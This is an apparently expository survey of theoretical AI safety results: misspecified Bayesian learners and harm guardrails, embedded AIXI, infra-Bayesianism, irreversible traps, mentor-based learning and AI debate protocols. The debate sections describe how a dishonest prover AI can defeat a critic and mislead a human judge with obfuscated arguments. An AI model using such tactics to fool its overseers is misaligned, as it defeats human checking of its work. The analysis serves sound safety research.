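Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and starts out giving them equal probability. Each head is three times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each tail is three times less probable. The posterior odds in favour of 75% are therefore

3^(heads − tails).

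A lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to 1. A lead of 100, which is not unusual after 10,000 flips, gives odds of about 5 × 10^47 to 1. But with probability 1, a fair coin's lead reaches every whole number, positive and negative, infinitely often, so the learner switches forever between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

The learner's log-loss guarantee still holds, so its total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. However, both hypotheses lose about 0.14 nats more per flip than the truth does, so after 10,000 flips the learner is about 1,400 nats behind the truth.

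The harm bound fails here too. Suppose an action does harm if the next flip lands heads, and the guardrail uses α = 0.01. Once there have been five more tails than heads, the 75% hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1/244 and drops out. The guardrail then estimates the risk of harm at 25%, but the true risk is 50%. This has about an even chance of happening within the first 55 flips, and for any α above zero it is certain to happen eventually.

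Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing from the hypotheses, and the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by expected log loss. With this coin, both theories are equally close, so the posterior concentrates on the same two theories it started with.

### Why an agent does not fit among its own hypotheses

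An agent that is part of its environment faces an obstacle in principle to avoiding misspecification by adding more hypotheses. An exact model of the environment must include the agent, along with the agent's own model. A program can contain a complete description of itself, but a Bayesian learner also has to work out what each hypothesis predicts. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to do this for all its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does. The hypotheses then can't include an exact model of the agent, or of the environment that contains it.

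Predictions can also change what they are about, as when a player of matching pennies does the opposite of a forecast.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines this problem for AIXI. The original AIXI is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The paper studies joint AIXI, a version whose hypotheses cover the whole history, including the agent's own actions. As the previous section explained, AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, so the assumption that the class contains it has grade 1.

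Since little is known about the action sequence, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They show that in an environment where each observation copies the action before it, there is a sequence of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. Every hypothesis in its class must predict the actions too, so a hypothesis can gain probability by predicting actions well while being wrong about observations. The ln(1/w) bound does not help, because no program can produce this sequence of actions and no hypothesis covers it.

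Wyeth and Hutter also prove a positive result for joint AIXI. The probabilities in its universal mixture add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If joint AIXI rescales them at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict any computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions. The copying environment is a witness, so this theorem gets grade 4. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to environments that involve chance. Their negative result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions, since it may never choose the damaging ones. Their preferred solution is a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. This version belongs to its own class but needs unlimited computing power.

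### Hypotheses that leave some things open

The copying rule is easy to state, but the trouble comes from requiring every hypothesis to forecast the actions as well. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, drops this requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which observations copy actions. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The agent can hold a prior over these sets, but within a set it assumes the worst and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The truth need only lie in one of the sets. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite string of bits. A hypothesis can specify that every second bit is zero and leave the other bits open, even if no program could compute them.

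The weaker premise can always be satisfied trivially, because the set of all distributions contains the true one. But the worst case over that set is the lowest possible reward, so the guarantee is empty. A useful set must be small enough to guarantee more than that and large enough to contain the true distribution.

A small example shows that both are possible at once. Two slot machines, A and B, pay either 0 or 1 each round. One hypothesis is that A always pays with probability at least 0.6, while B's odds can be anything. The other is that B always pays with probability at least 0.6, while A's odds can be anything. One of these hypotheses is true, but within its limits the owner may reset the odds before every round, based on all past play, by a method that no program could carry out. A player can start with A and switch permanently to B if total winnings ever fall 200 below an average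 of 0.6 per round. If the first hypothesis is true, the chance of leaving A within 10,000 rounds is less than 1 in 1,000. If the second is true, the player falls about 200 short before switching. In either case, the player's expected winnings over the 10,000 rounds are at most about 0.02 per round below 0.6.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove much more general results of this kind. They measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis allows, and let the environment choose adversarially within that hypothesis. In one result, a learner attempts a task with S states and A actions in T episodes of H steps each, and its total regret is at most on the order of H·√(S³·A·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. These theorems have grade 4, and their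 witnesses include opponents that no Bayesian learner could list. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple choices. In one test, the agent chose between two arms of a machine. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose the second arm.

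In another test, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that gave them a prior probability of only 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct prior, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

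Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior misspecified, but its hypotheses included the true world, with a prior probability of 1/200. It could therefore lose at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats, in forecasting, yet its median regret was about 610. So the experiment shows the danger of a badly weighted prior, but gives little evidence about what happens when the true world is missing from the prior.

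### Whether a nearly true hypothesis is enough

A natural defence of the Bayesian results is that no model is exactly right and a good approximation is enough. The coin example partly supports this. Suppose the learner's hypotheses are 49% and 51%. Its posterior still swings between them forever, and after a million flips it may well be almost certain of one. But its forecasts are never off by more than one percentage point, and it loses only about 0.0002 nats per flip.

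A learner can do well even when it gives the truth zero prior probability (w = 0). If it spreads its prior evenly over all coin biases between 0 and 1, the true bias of 0.5 has zero probability, yet the learner typically loses only about 4 nats in 10,000 flips. More generally, *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* reports that for any predictor, some Bayesian predictor matches it up to a loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Finding the right prior for that Bayesian predictor is the hard part.

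Even this broad class of biases approximates some sequences poorly. Suppose the "coin" gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side. Appel and Kosoy raise a related objection to regret bounds that add a penalty for how far the model is from reality. Such bounds typically require the model to be close to reality everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

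For safety, the more serious problem is that a hypothesis can be close in log loss and still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a machine causes a fatal accident once in a million steps, and the learner's only hypothesis puts the rate at once in a trillion. This error adds about 0.000013 nats of log loss per step, a fifteenth of what the 49% hypothesis adds on the coin. The hypothesis is an excellent approximation by that measure, but it understates the danger by a factor of a million, so a guardrail that used only this hypothesis would approve the machine.

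An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could instead include every accident rate up to one in 500,000. This set contains the true rate, and its worst case is only twice the true rate. The limit would still need evidence. About 1.5 million steps without an accident would support it with 95% confidence, if the rate stays constant. The evidence for the theorems in this section comes from proofs and toy simulations, so none of the theorems reaches grade 5.

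## Learning where mistakes can be permanent: ergodicity

A learner whose hypotheses include the true world can still fail, because it may have to run an experiment it cannot undo to find out which hypothesis is true. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, assume there are no such experiments.

### Two doors

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing its environment. Over m steps, it is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the learner's policy. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than m, because the average loss per step then shrinks to zero.

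Suppose a learner has to open one of two doors. One gives it a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other gives it 0 forever. The good door is A in world 1 and B in world 2. The learner knows all this, but not which world it is in. If it opens door A with probability p, its expected regret over m steps is (1 − p)·m in world 1 and p·m in world 2. These add up to m, so for any p, the expected regret is at least m/2 in at least one of the worlds.

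The learner gets no information before it chooses, so a better algorithm would not help. Realizability doesn't help either. A learner that gives each world a prior probability of 50% forecasts well, but if it goes through the bad door, its reward stays at 0 forever, even though it predicts this correctly.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses this example from Hutter to conclude that no algorithm can learn in all environments. So a theorem that assumed a learner whose average regret vanishes in every possible environment would have grade 1.

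### How the usual proofs exclude traps

Many of the theorems concern Markov decision processes. These are environments with states, in which the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and the action. A trap is a state from which the learner can never recover the reward it could have had, like the room behind the bad door. Theorists use several related conditions to exclude traps:

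- An environment is communicating if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state.
- It is ergodic, in the strict sense that Leike's thesis uses, if the agent gets back to its starting state whatever policy it follows.
- It is recoverable, in a sense that the thesis introduces, if an agent that has behaved badly for a long time can still get almost as much value as one that has behaved well.

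A town where drivers can get from any street to any other is communicating. It is not strictly ergodic, because a driver can circle one block forever. Many authors also call communicating environments ergodic, and this weaker condition is enough to rule out permanent mistakes.

Proofs often use the assumption to limit how long it takes to recover from a mistake. The thesis cites a regret bound by Auer and colleagues on the order of d·S·√(A·t) for t steps, S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The diameter, d, is roughly the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. A learner that ends up in the wrong state can reach the right one in about d steps, so it loses at most about d in reward. In the two-door example, the learner can't go back, so d is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

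A state that is very hard to leave has almost the same effect. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on average regret after 100 million steps is 0.04 per step, ignoring constants. If the agent needs a million steps to leave one of the states, the bound exceeds the total reward available until about 1.6 × 10^15 steps have passed.

Other proofs divide time into episodes and return the learner to the start after each one. With episodes of ten steps, a learner that opens the wrong door loses at most 10 and learns to avoid it, so its total regret stays at or below 10 over any number of episodes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a variant without actual resets, which compares the learner in each episode with the best policy from the learner's current position. A learner behind the bad door then has no further regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms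 with good guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Small mazes in which no door locks behind the agent meet the premises of the ergodic theorems, so those premises get grade 4. Resets also exist in some real applications. Leike points out in his thesis that a program that loses an Atari game can play it again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another try. For Atari games, the premises of the episodic theorems arguably reach grade 5, although these games have so many states that bounds which grow with S are usually vacuous.

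### When some policy does well everywhere

For a Bayesian agent to do well in every environment of a class, there must be one policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in each of them. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that this condition is also sufficient, provided the true environment is in the class.

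The proof starts with a policy that falls short of the best possible average reward by at most, say, 0.00001 in every environment. The Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest average reward across its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, so its weighted average shortfall is also at most 0.00001. Shortfalls can't be negative, so if the true environment has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the agent's shortfall there is at most 1,000 × 0.00001, or 0.01. As the first policy's shortfalls go to zero over longer lifetimes, so does the agent's.

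The theorem has grade 4 because ergodic Markov decision processes meet Hutter's condition and the two-door example does not. When rewards are discounted, however, Hutter's result for ergodic processes requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it ages.

The same issue arises for Thompson sampling in Leike's thesis. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's average regret goes to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some mild conditions. The definition of recoverability compares two agents that both act optimally from step t onward, one that has acted optimally from the start and one that followed the worst possible policy until then. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected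 values from step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the only reward is 1 per step in the last room of a corridor, and a bad policy has left the agent ten rooms away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 65% of the value by walking back, whenever it sets out. Because this loss doesn't shrink over time, the corridor is not recoverable, even though no mistake in it is permanent. Leike acknowledges that a constant discount factor makes recoverability a very strong assumption. He also suggests weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent look further ahead over time. The same walk then loses about 5% of the value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000, so the corridor is recoverable. Every finite communicating environment is recoverable under this weighting, so this theorem gets grade 4.

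Discounting can cause large regret where recovery is impossible, even if the agent knows its environment fully. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then nothing, and another gives 0.5 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first door has a normalized value of 0.65 and the second 0.5. An agent that knows all this opens the first door, and its regret over a long horizon of m steps is m/2 − 10.

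### Agents that try everything

Theorists who want to cover every computable environment often settle for asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected reward eventually comes close to the best any policy could get from the agent's current position. An agent behind the bad door meets this standard because all policies do equally well from there.

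*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this modest aim is dangerous. Suppose an agent always has a red button within reach but presses it only five times in its life. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would have the same experience, so it would never press a sixth time and would miss the maximum reward at every step. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal. So an asymptotically optimal agent must press the button infinitely often, and the same argument applies to any computable course of action that it keeps having the opportunity to take. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 0.004%.

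The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, "incapacitated". The proof needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which excludes environments where the agent's value approaches the maximum. Any environment whose rewards never exceed 0.9 meets this assumption, and an idealized agent called Inq is asymptotically optimal in the required sense if it discounts with a constant factor. The theorem therefore has grade 4. Cohen and colleagues also say that the result holds without the No Heaven assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Thompson sampling.

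"Incapacitated" is too strong a word for some of the cases it covers. An event counts as accessible only if the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Suppose pressing a button could destroy the agent, with a risk of 1/4 on the first press, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. An agent that keeps pressing forever has a 50% chance of never being destroyed. If it survives, it counts as incapacitated because destruction has become inaccessible, but the button has just become safer and the agent has lost no ability. The theorem thus shows that unlimited exploration is fatal where a danger persists, which is still a serious result.

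Cohen and colleagues criticize the ergodicity assumption. They write that algorithms that expect Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but algorithms that expect ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones. They suggest that the assumption "may have led us entirely astray" in the search for safe ways to explore. This criticism seems fair when ergodic guarantees are applied to dangerous environments, because those guarantees concern only mistakes that the agent can recover from.

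The theorem does not apply to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step on, or never, and the agent assigns "never" a probability of 50%. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should try it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that action 1 will ever give a reward is about 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent then settles for 1/2 forever and may miss a reward twice as large. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring in this way.

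They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simulation of a simple non-ergodic environment with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

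The proof assumes that the environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, and that Mentee cares little about the distant future. A program can play the mentor in a simulated world, so these premises have grade 4. Safe exploration also requires the premise that the mentor can be trusted not to cause whatever the designers fear. Even a perfectly safe mentor doesn't control what Mentee does between explorations, when Mentee acts on its own estimates.

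### An advisor who never takes a fatal action

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning leaves the traps in the environment and adds an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets the advisor act and watches. In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that destroy long-term value, and it must take a long-term optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. If ε is 1%, the advisor can take suboptimal actions almost 99% of the time, as long as none of them destroys long-term value.

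The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the environment and the advisor's behavior. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and find the best action under it.
2. Check whether, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take that action in the current state.
3. If so, take the action. It is safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the advisor never takes a fatal action. If not, delegate to the advisor.
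4. Update the posterior, and strike off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold. After a fixed number of steps, draw a new hypothesis.

The two doors are a good witness for this theorem. Suppose the advisor always opens the good door. Whichever world the agent draws, it proposes a door that the advisor would never open in the other world, so it delegates. It then sees which door the advisor opens, without losing anything. A single piece of advice therefore solves a problem that no learner can solve alone. The theorem has grade 4.

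The general bound is weaker. If γ is the discount factor, average regret is at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an agent that looks about 100 million steps ahead, these figures are 0.01 and 100, ignoring constants. But the constants can be large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an ε of 0.1 and non-fatal errors that each lose about ten steps' worth of reward, the bound is vacuous unless the agent looks at least 300 million steps ahead, even if the theorem's one unspecified constant is 1.

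The ban on fatal actions also has to hold exactly. Suppose the advisor opens the bad door one time in a million, and both hypotheses allow for this. Then the advisor might open either door in either world, so every action passes the check in step 2. The agent opens whichever door is best in the world it has drawn, and half the time this is the bad one. Kosoy has worked on a version that allows the advisor a small probability of such errors, according to a 2019 discussion under the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*.

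### A reader checks for ergodicity

Kosoy first published a theorem of this kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers comment on each other's work. Michael Cohen, first author of the paper on curiosity, commented that he had searched the post for "ergodic" and was surprised not to find it. He searched for "reachable" and found a line in the proofs where Kosoy assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach all states from the starting state. Cohen objected that this might leave just one state, and concluded that the theorem seemed to apply only to ergodic environments.

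The premise was worth checking, but the objection appears to be mistaken. The line requires a way from the start to every other state, while ergodicity also requires a way back. With the two doors, the agent can reach every state from the start but cannot always return. Also, no action in an ergodic environment could destroy long-term value, so there would be no reason to require that the advisor avoid such actions.

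The thread contains no reply to Cohen, but the 2019 paper does answer the point, because its abstract reports a regret bound that doesn't assume episodes or a trap-free environment.

Another misunderstanding lasted longer. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter asked whether the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the human do so. "Not quite," Kosoy replied, and explained that the agent needs only enough confidence that the advisor could take it. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues still describes Kosoy's agent as the commenter had. In an informal discussion, a commenter can catch a missing premise quickly, but nobody has to reply, and the reply may not reach later papers.

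### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In the real world, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore allows infinitely many states and proves that a mentor alone is then not enough. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities.

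In the proof, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is always right, but learning which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 29,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 480,000 times. In the paper's construction, the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong choice can be only 1 in 120,000. Yet the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps, while the mentor's chance is 100%. In the worst case, this chance falls to zero as the horizon grows for any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps.

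The 2024 paper avoids this result by also assuming that the mentor's policy is simple, such as taking one action below a threshold and another above it. It left open whether an agent could earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026, Journal of Machine Learning Research) proves that an agent can do both. The agent's average regret and how often it asks for help both go to zero, with infinitely many states and no resets. The paper measures regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path, so if the agent falls into a trap, its regret includes the whole loss.

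Instead of ergodicity, Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who can show the agent what to do in any state, a known class of policies that meets standard learning assumptions, and "local generalization". Local generalization means the agent can transfer what it learns in one state to similar states, though less reliably the more they differ. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks the mentor for help when its current state is too different from those it knows.

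A problem can have both transfer between states and a simple mentor policy. For example, suppose a car's state is the iciness of the road on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor keeps driving when the iciness is below 0.6 and stops when it is above. The risk of doing the opposite of the mentor is the distance from 0.6, so it grows gradually. If the car crashes, it gets no reward from then on. The approach gets grade 4 because of examples like this.

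An actual cliff fits the premise much less well. A step forward may be safe one meter from the edge and fatal a few centimeters closer, so two very similar states call for different actions. A designer could choose a similarity measure that treats these states as far apart, but would need to know roughly where the edge is.

The number of features that describe a state matters even more. With n features, the bound on total regret over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on average regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps with one feature, but only after 10^22 steps with ten.

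Plaut and colleagues state that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states. But the bound in the 2019 paper depends on the number of hypotheses, and the number of states could affect it only indirectly, through the loss from non-fatal errors. Kosoy's agent can do much better than a poor advisor, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

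### Who could be the advisor

Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. These examples make the premise plausible for familiar tasks, but doctors and drivers sometimes make fatal mistakes, and nobody could confirm by observation that an advisor's rate of fatal errors is exactly zero. The examples are not measurements, so the theorems about advisors stay at grade 4.

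A mentor may be safe to learn from even if they are not a good judge of danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may never carry out some very dangerous sequences of actions, because these are complicated and unfamiliar, even though they would not recognize the danger if an AI proposed one. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of asking them to veto the agent's plans.

In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy suggested a weaker premise for more general environments: the advisor's path never strays too far from the best one, measured by the time needed to return to it. A commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that look reasonable have no very important irreversible consequences, so the premise could hold approximately. Both may be right about different tasks, and the disagreement is partly about facts measurable in a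 particular application.

The 2017 post calls its requirement on the advisor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes someone who can already avoid any catastrophe. The difficulty is greater for Kosoy's own purpose, which includes having a safe AI block a dangerous one. A human advisor cannot do that alone, and doing nothing in that situation can be fatal, so an advisor who avoids fatal actions may not exist.

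## Debate between AIs of similar capability

AI systems increasingly produce work that is too long or too difficult for a person to check, such as a large program or a research report. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI look for flaws in such work while the first AI defends it. A human then judges only the narrow point on which the two end up disagreeing. Theorems about debate have to assume something about what the two AIs can do, and researchers have changed that assumption several times since 2018, usually because the previous one was unrealistic.

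### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Suppose one AI, the prover, claims that a computation of a million steps ends with the answer yes. A judge with time to check only one step can still find out whether this is true. The prover writes down the contents of the computer's memory halfway through the computation. A second AI, the critic, picks the half in which it sees an error, and the prover writes down the contents at the middle of that half. They repeat this until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. If the answer is wrong, at least one half always contains an error, so the critic wins if it can always tell which one.

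Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but small problems don't require it. A laptop can search every possible game of tic-tac-toe, so two laptops debating who wins from a given position have enough computing power for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore has grade 4.

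No real debater comes close to having unlimited computation for the problems people need help with. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that under a protocol designed for unlimited debaters, the honest debater may be able to win only by searching through all possible solutions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes showed in 2020 that matching a limited critic against an equally limited prover is not enough.

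Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two random primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. The prover still claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic has run the test too, so it knows that one range contains a factor, but it has to guess which. The prover then splits the chosen range into ten again. After about 300 rounds a single number is left, and the chance that the critic guessed right every time is about 1 in 10^300. If it guessed wrong even once, the judge sees a number that doesn't divide x, and the prover wins.

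Barnes's example is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Although the prover is no more capable than the critic, it wins because the rules require the critic to locate the error. The theorem therefore depends on its assumption of unlimited computing power. Barnes had also encountered obfuscated arguments outside number theory, in experiments with human debaters.

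### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues restored the guarantee in 2024 by making the prover write out its argument in full. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the full argument takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the human's workload doesn't grow with T. The trick with the ranges no longer works, because the prover would have to write out about 10^300 divisions.

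In exchange, the theorem covers a narrower class of problems. It applies only to claims that a person could verify by reading the entire argument, given enough time. To defend a large program, the prover would have to document why every piece of code works. The 2023 preprint also acknowledges that its model may give the debaters too much power, because it assumes that they can predict human judgments very accurately.

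People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem in the preprint treats each human answer as random. In one example, the debaters review studies on caffeine and learning, and the prover might state that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the critic objects, raters vote, and the prover wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

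This theorem also assumes that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K·δ. The number of judgments is then on the order of K², however long the argument is, but the constant factor is large. In the protocol as printed, the judge collects 192·(150K)²·ln 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants instead.

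Any short program whose steps people can check meets the premises, so both theorems have grade 4.

### A critic that only has to be uncertain

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking claims into parts, but they gave the second AI an easier job. Instead of finding the flaw, it estimates probabilities, so they call it the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

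1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the current claim into several subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim was too high or too low, or declines to bet. It gains if the new probabilities bear it out and loses if they point the other way.
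5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. Similarly, the estimator can be certain that x is not prime while remaining unsure about each range.

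The first half of the main theorem, called completeness, guarantees an honest prover at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. It assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subproblem in its argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the verdict on the main claim. If the estimator lies about the main claim, it must either tell the truth in some later round or face the human judge at the end. The prover is rewarded at that point, and the stakes are by then high enough for the reward to outweigh its earlier losses.

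The second half, soundness, is about dishonest provers. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that keeps the prover's average reward low if the prover often answers wrongly. Soundness requires neither stability nor solvable subproblems, so although the protocol may reject a correct claim when an argument is unstable, it still doesn't reward false ones.

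The premise about subproblems excludes some arguments for true claims. A prover trying to show that x is *not* prime can't use the ten ranges, because it doesn't know which one contains the factor. It has to argue from the steps of the Miller–Rabin test. Irving explained why the premise is needed in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the protocol. Without the premise, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic code with enormous redundancy. There would always be plenty of evidence, but it would consist of answers that nobody can work out.

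Soundness also requires the two AIs to be similar, because the proof lets the estimator run the prover's strategy at every step of its calculation. A commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger or very different. He added that he and his coauthors had probably failed to say this explicitly because they had taken it for granted for years. The mathematics does include the premise, as a set of functions that both debaters can use, but a careful reader still missed it.

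### What stability measures

In the revised paper, an argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ·ε, so a lower ρ is better.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vote among published papers. Suppose the prover argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most papers on the subject, 66 out of 99, support it. Seventeen errors among those 66 would overturn the majority. If each of the 66 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is 0.66. The probability of 17 or more errors is then at most 0.66/17, or 3.9%, even if errors tend to occur together. The stability is therefore 66/17, or about 4.

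If only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority. If each of the 50 has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 50%, so the stability is 50. An argument that depends on all q of its subclaims, as a mathematical proof does, also has stability q.

The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem failed. That definition limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims. If the conditional probabilities for the 66 papers are never off by more than 1%, 17 errors almost never occur, so the argument looks extremely stable. But an estimator can claim that 17 randomly chosen papers are all wrong in 3.9% of cases. Each paper's overall probability is then off by only 1%, while the verdict is off by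 3.9%. An honest prover would seldom get to challenge the conditional probabilities, because they are badly off only in the rare cases where errors have begun to appear.

The July 2026 revision uses overall probabilities instead. A footnote credits the last three authors with finding and fixing the error, and the acknowledgments thank Lean for exposing gaps in the middle author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof. The original theorem was false rather than vacuous, because its premises could hold while its conclusion failed. The five-grade scale therefore doesn't cover it, although working through an example such as the vote can expose both falsity and vacuity.

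The first version also described a way to make arguments stable, which is to gather many independent pieces of evidence for each point and go with the majority. According to that version, no number of questions to the human judge can verify that the evidence is independent. Verifying this requires knowing how the evidence was produced. A lack of independence threatens safety as well as usefulness, because if most of the 99 papers rely on the same faulty dataset, the majority vote may be very stable and still give the wrong answer.

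### "Comparable" effort in numbers

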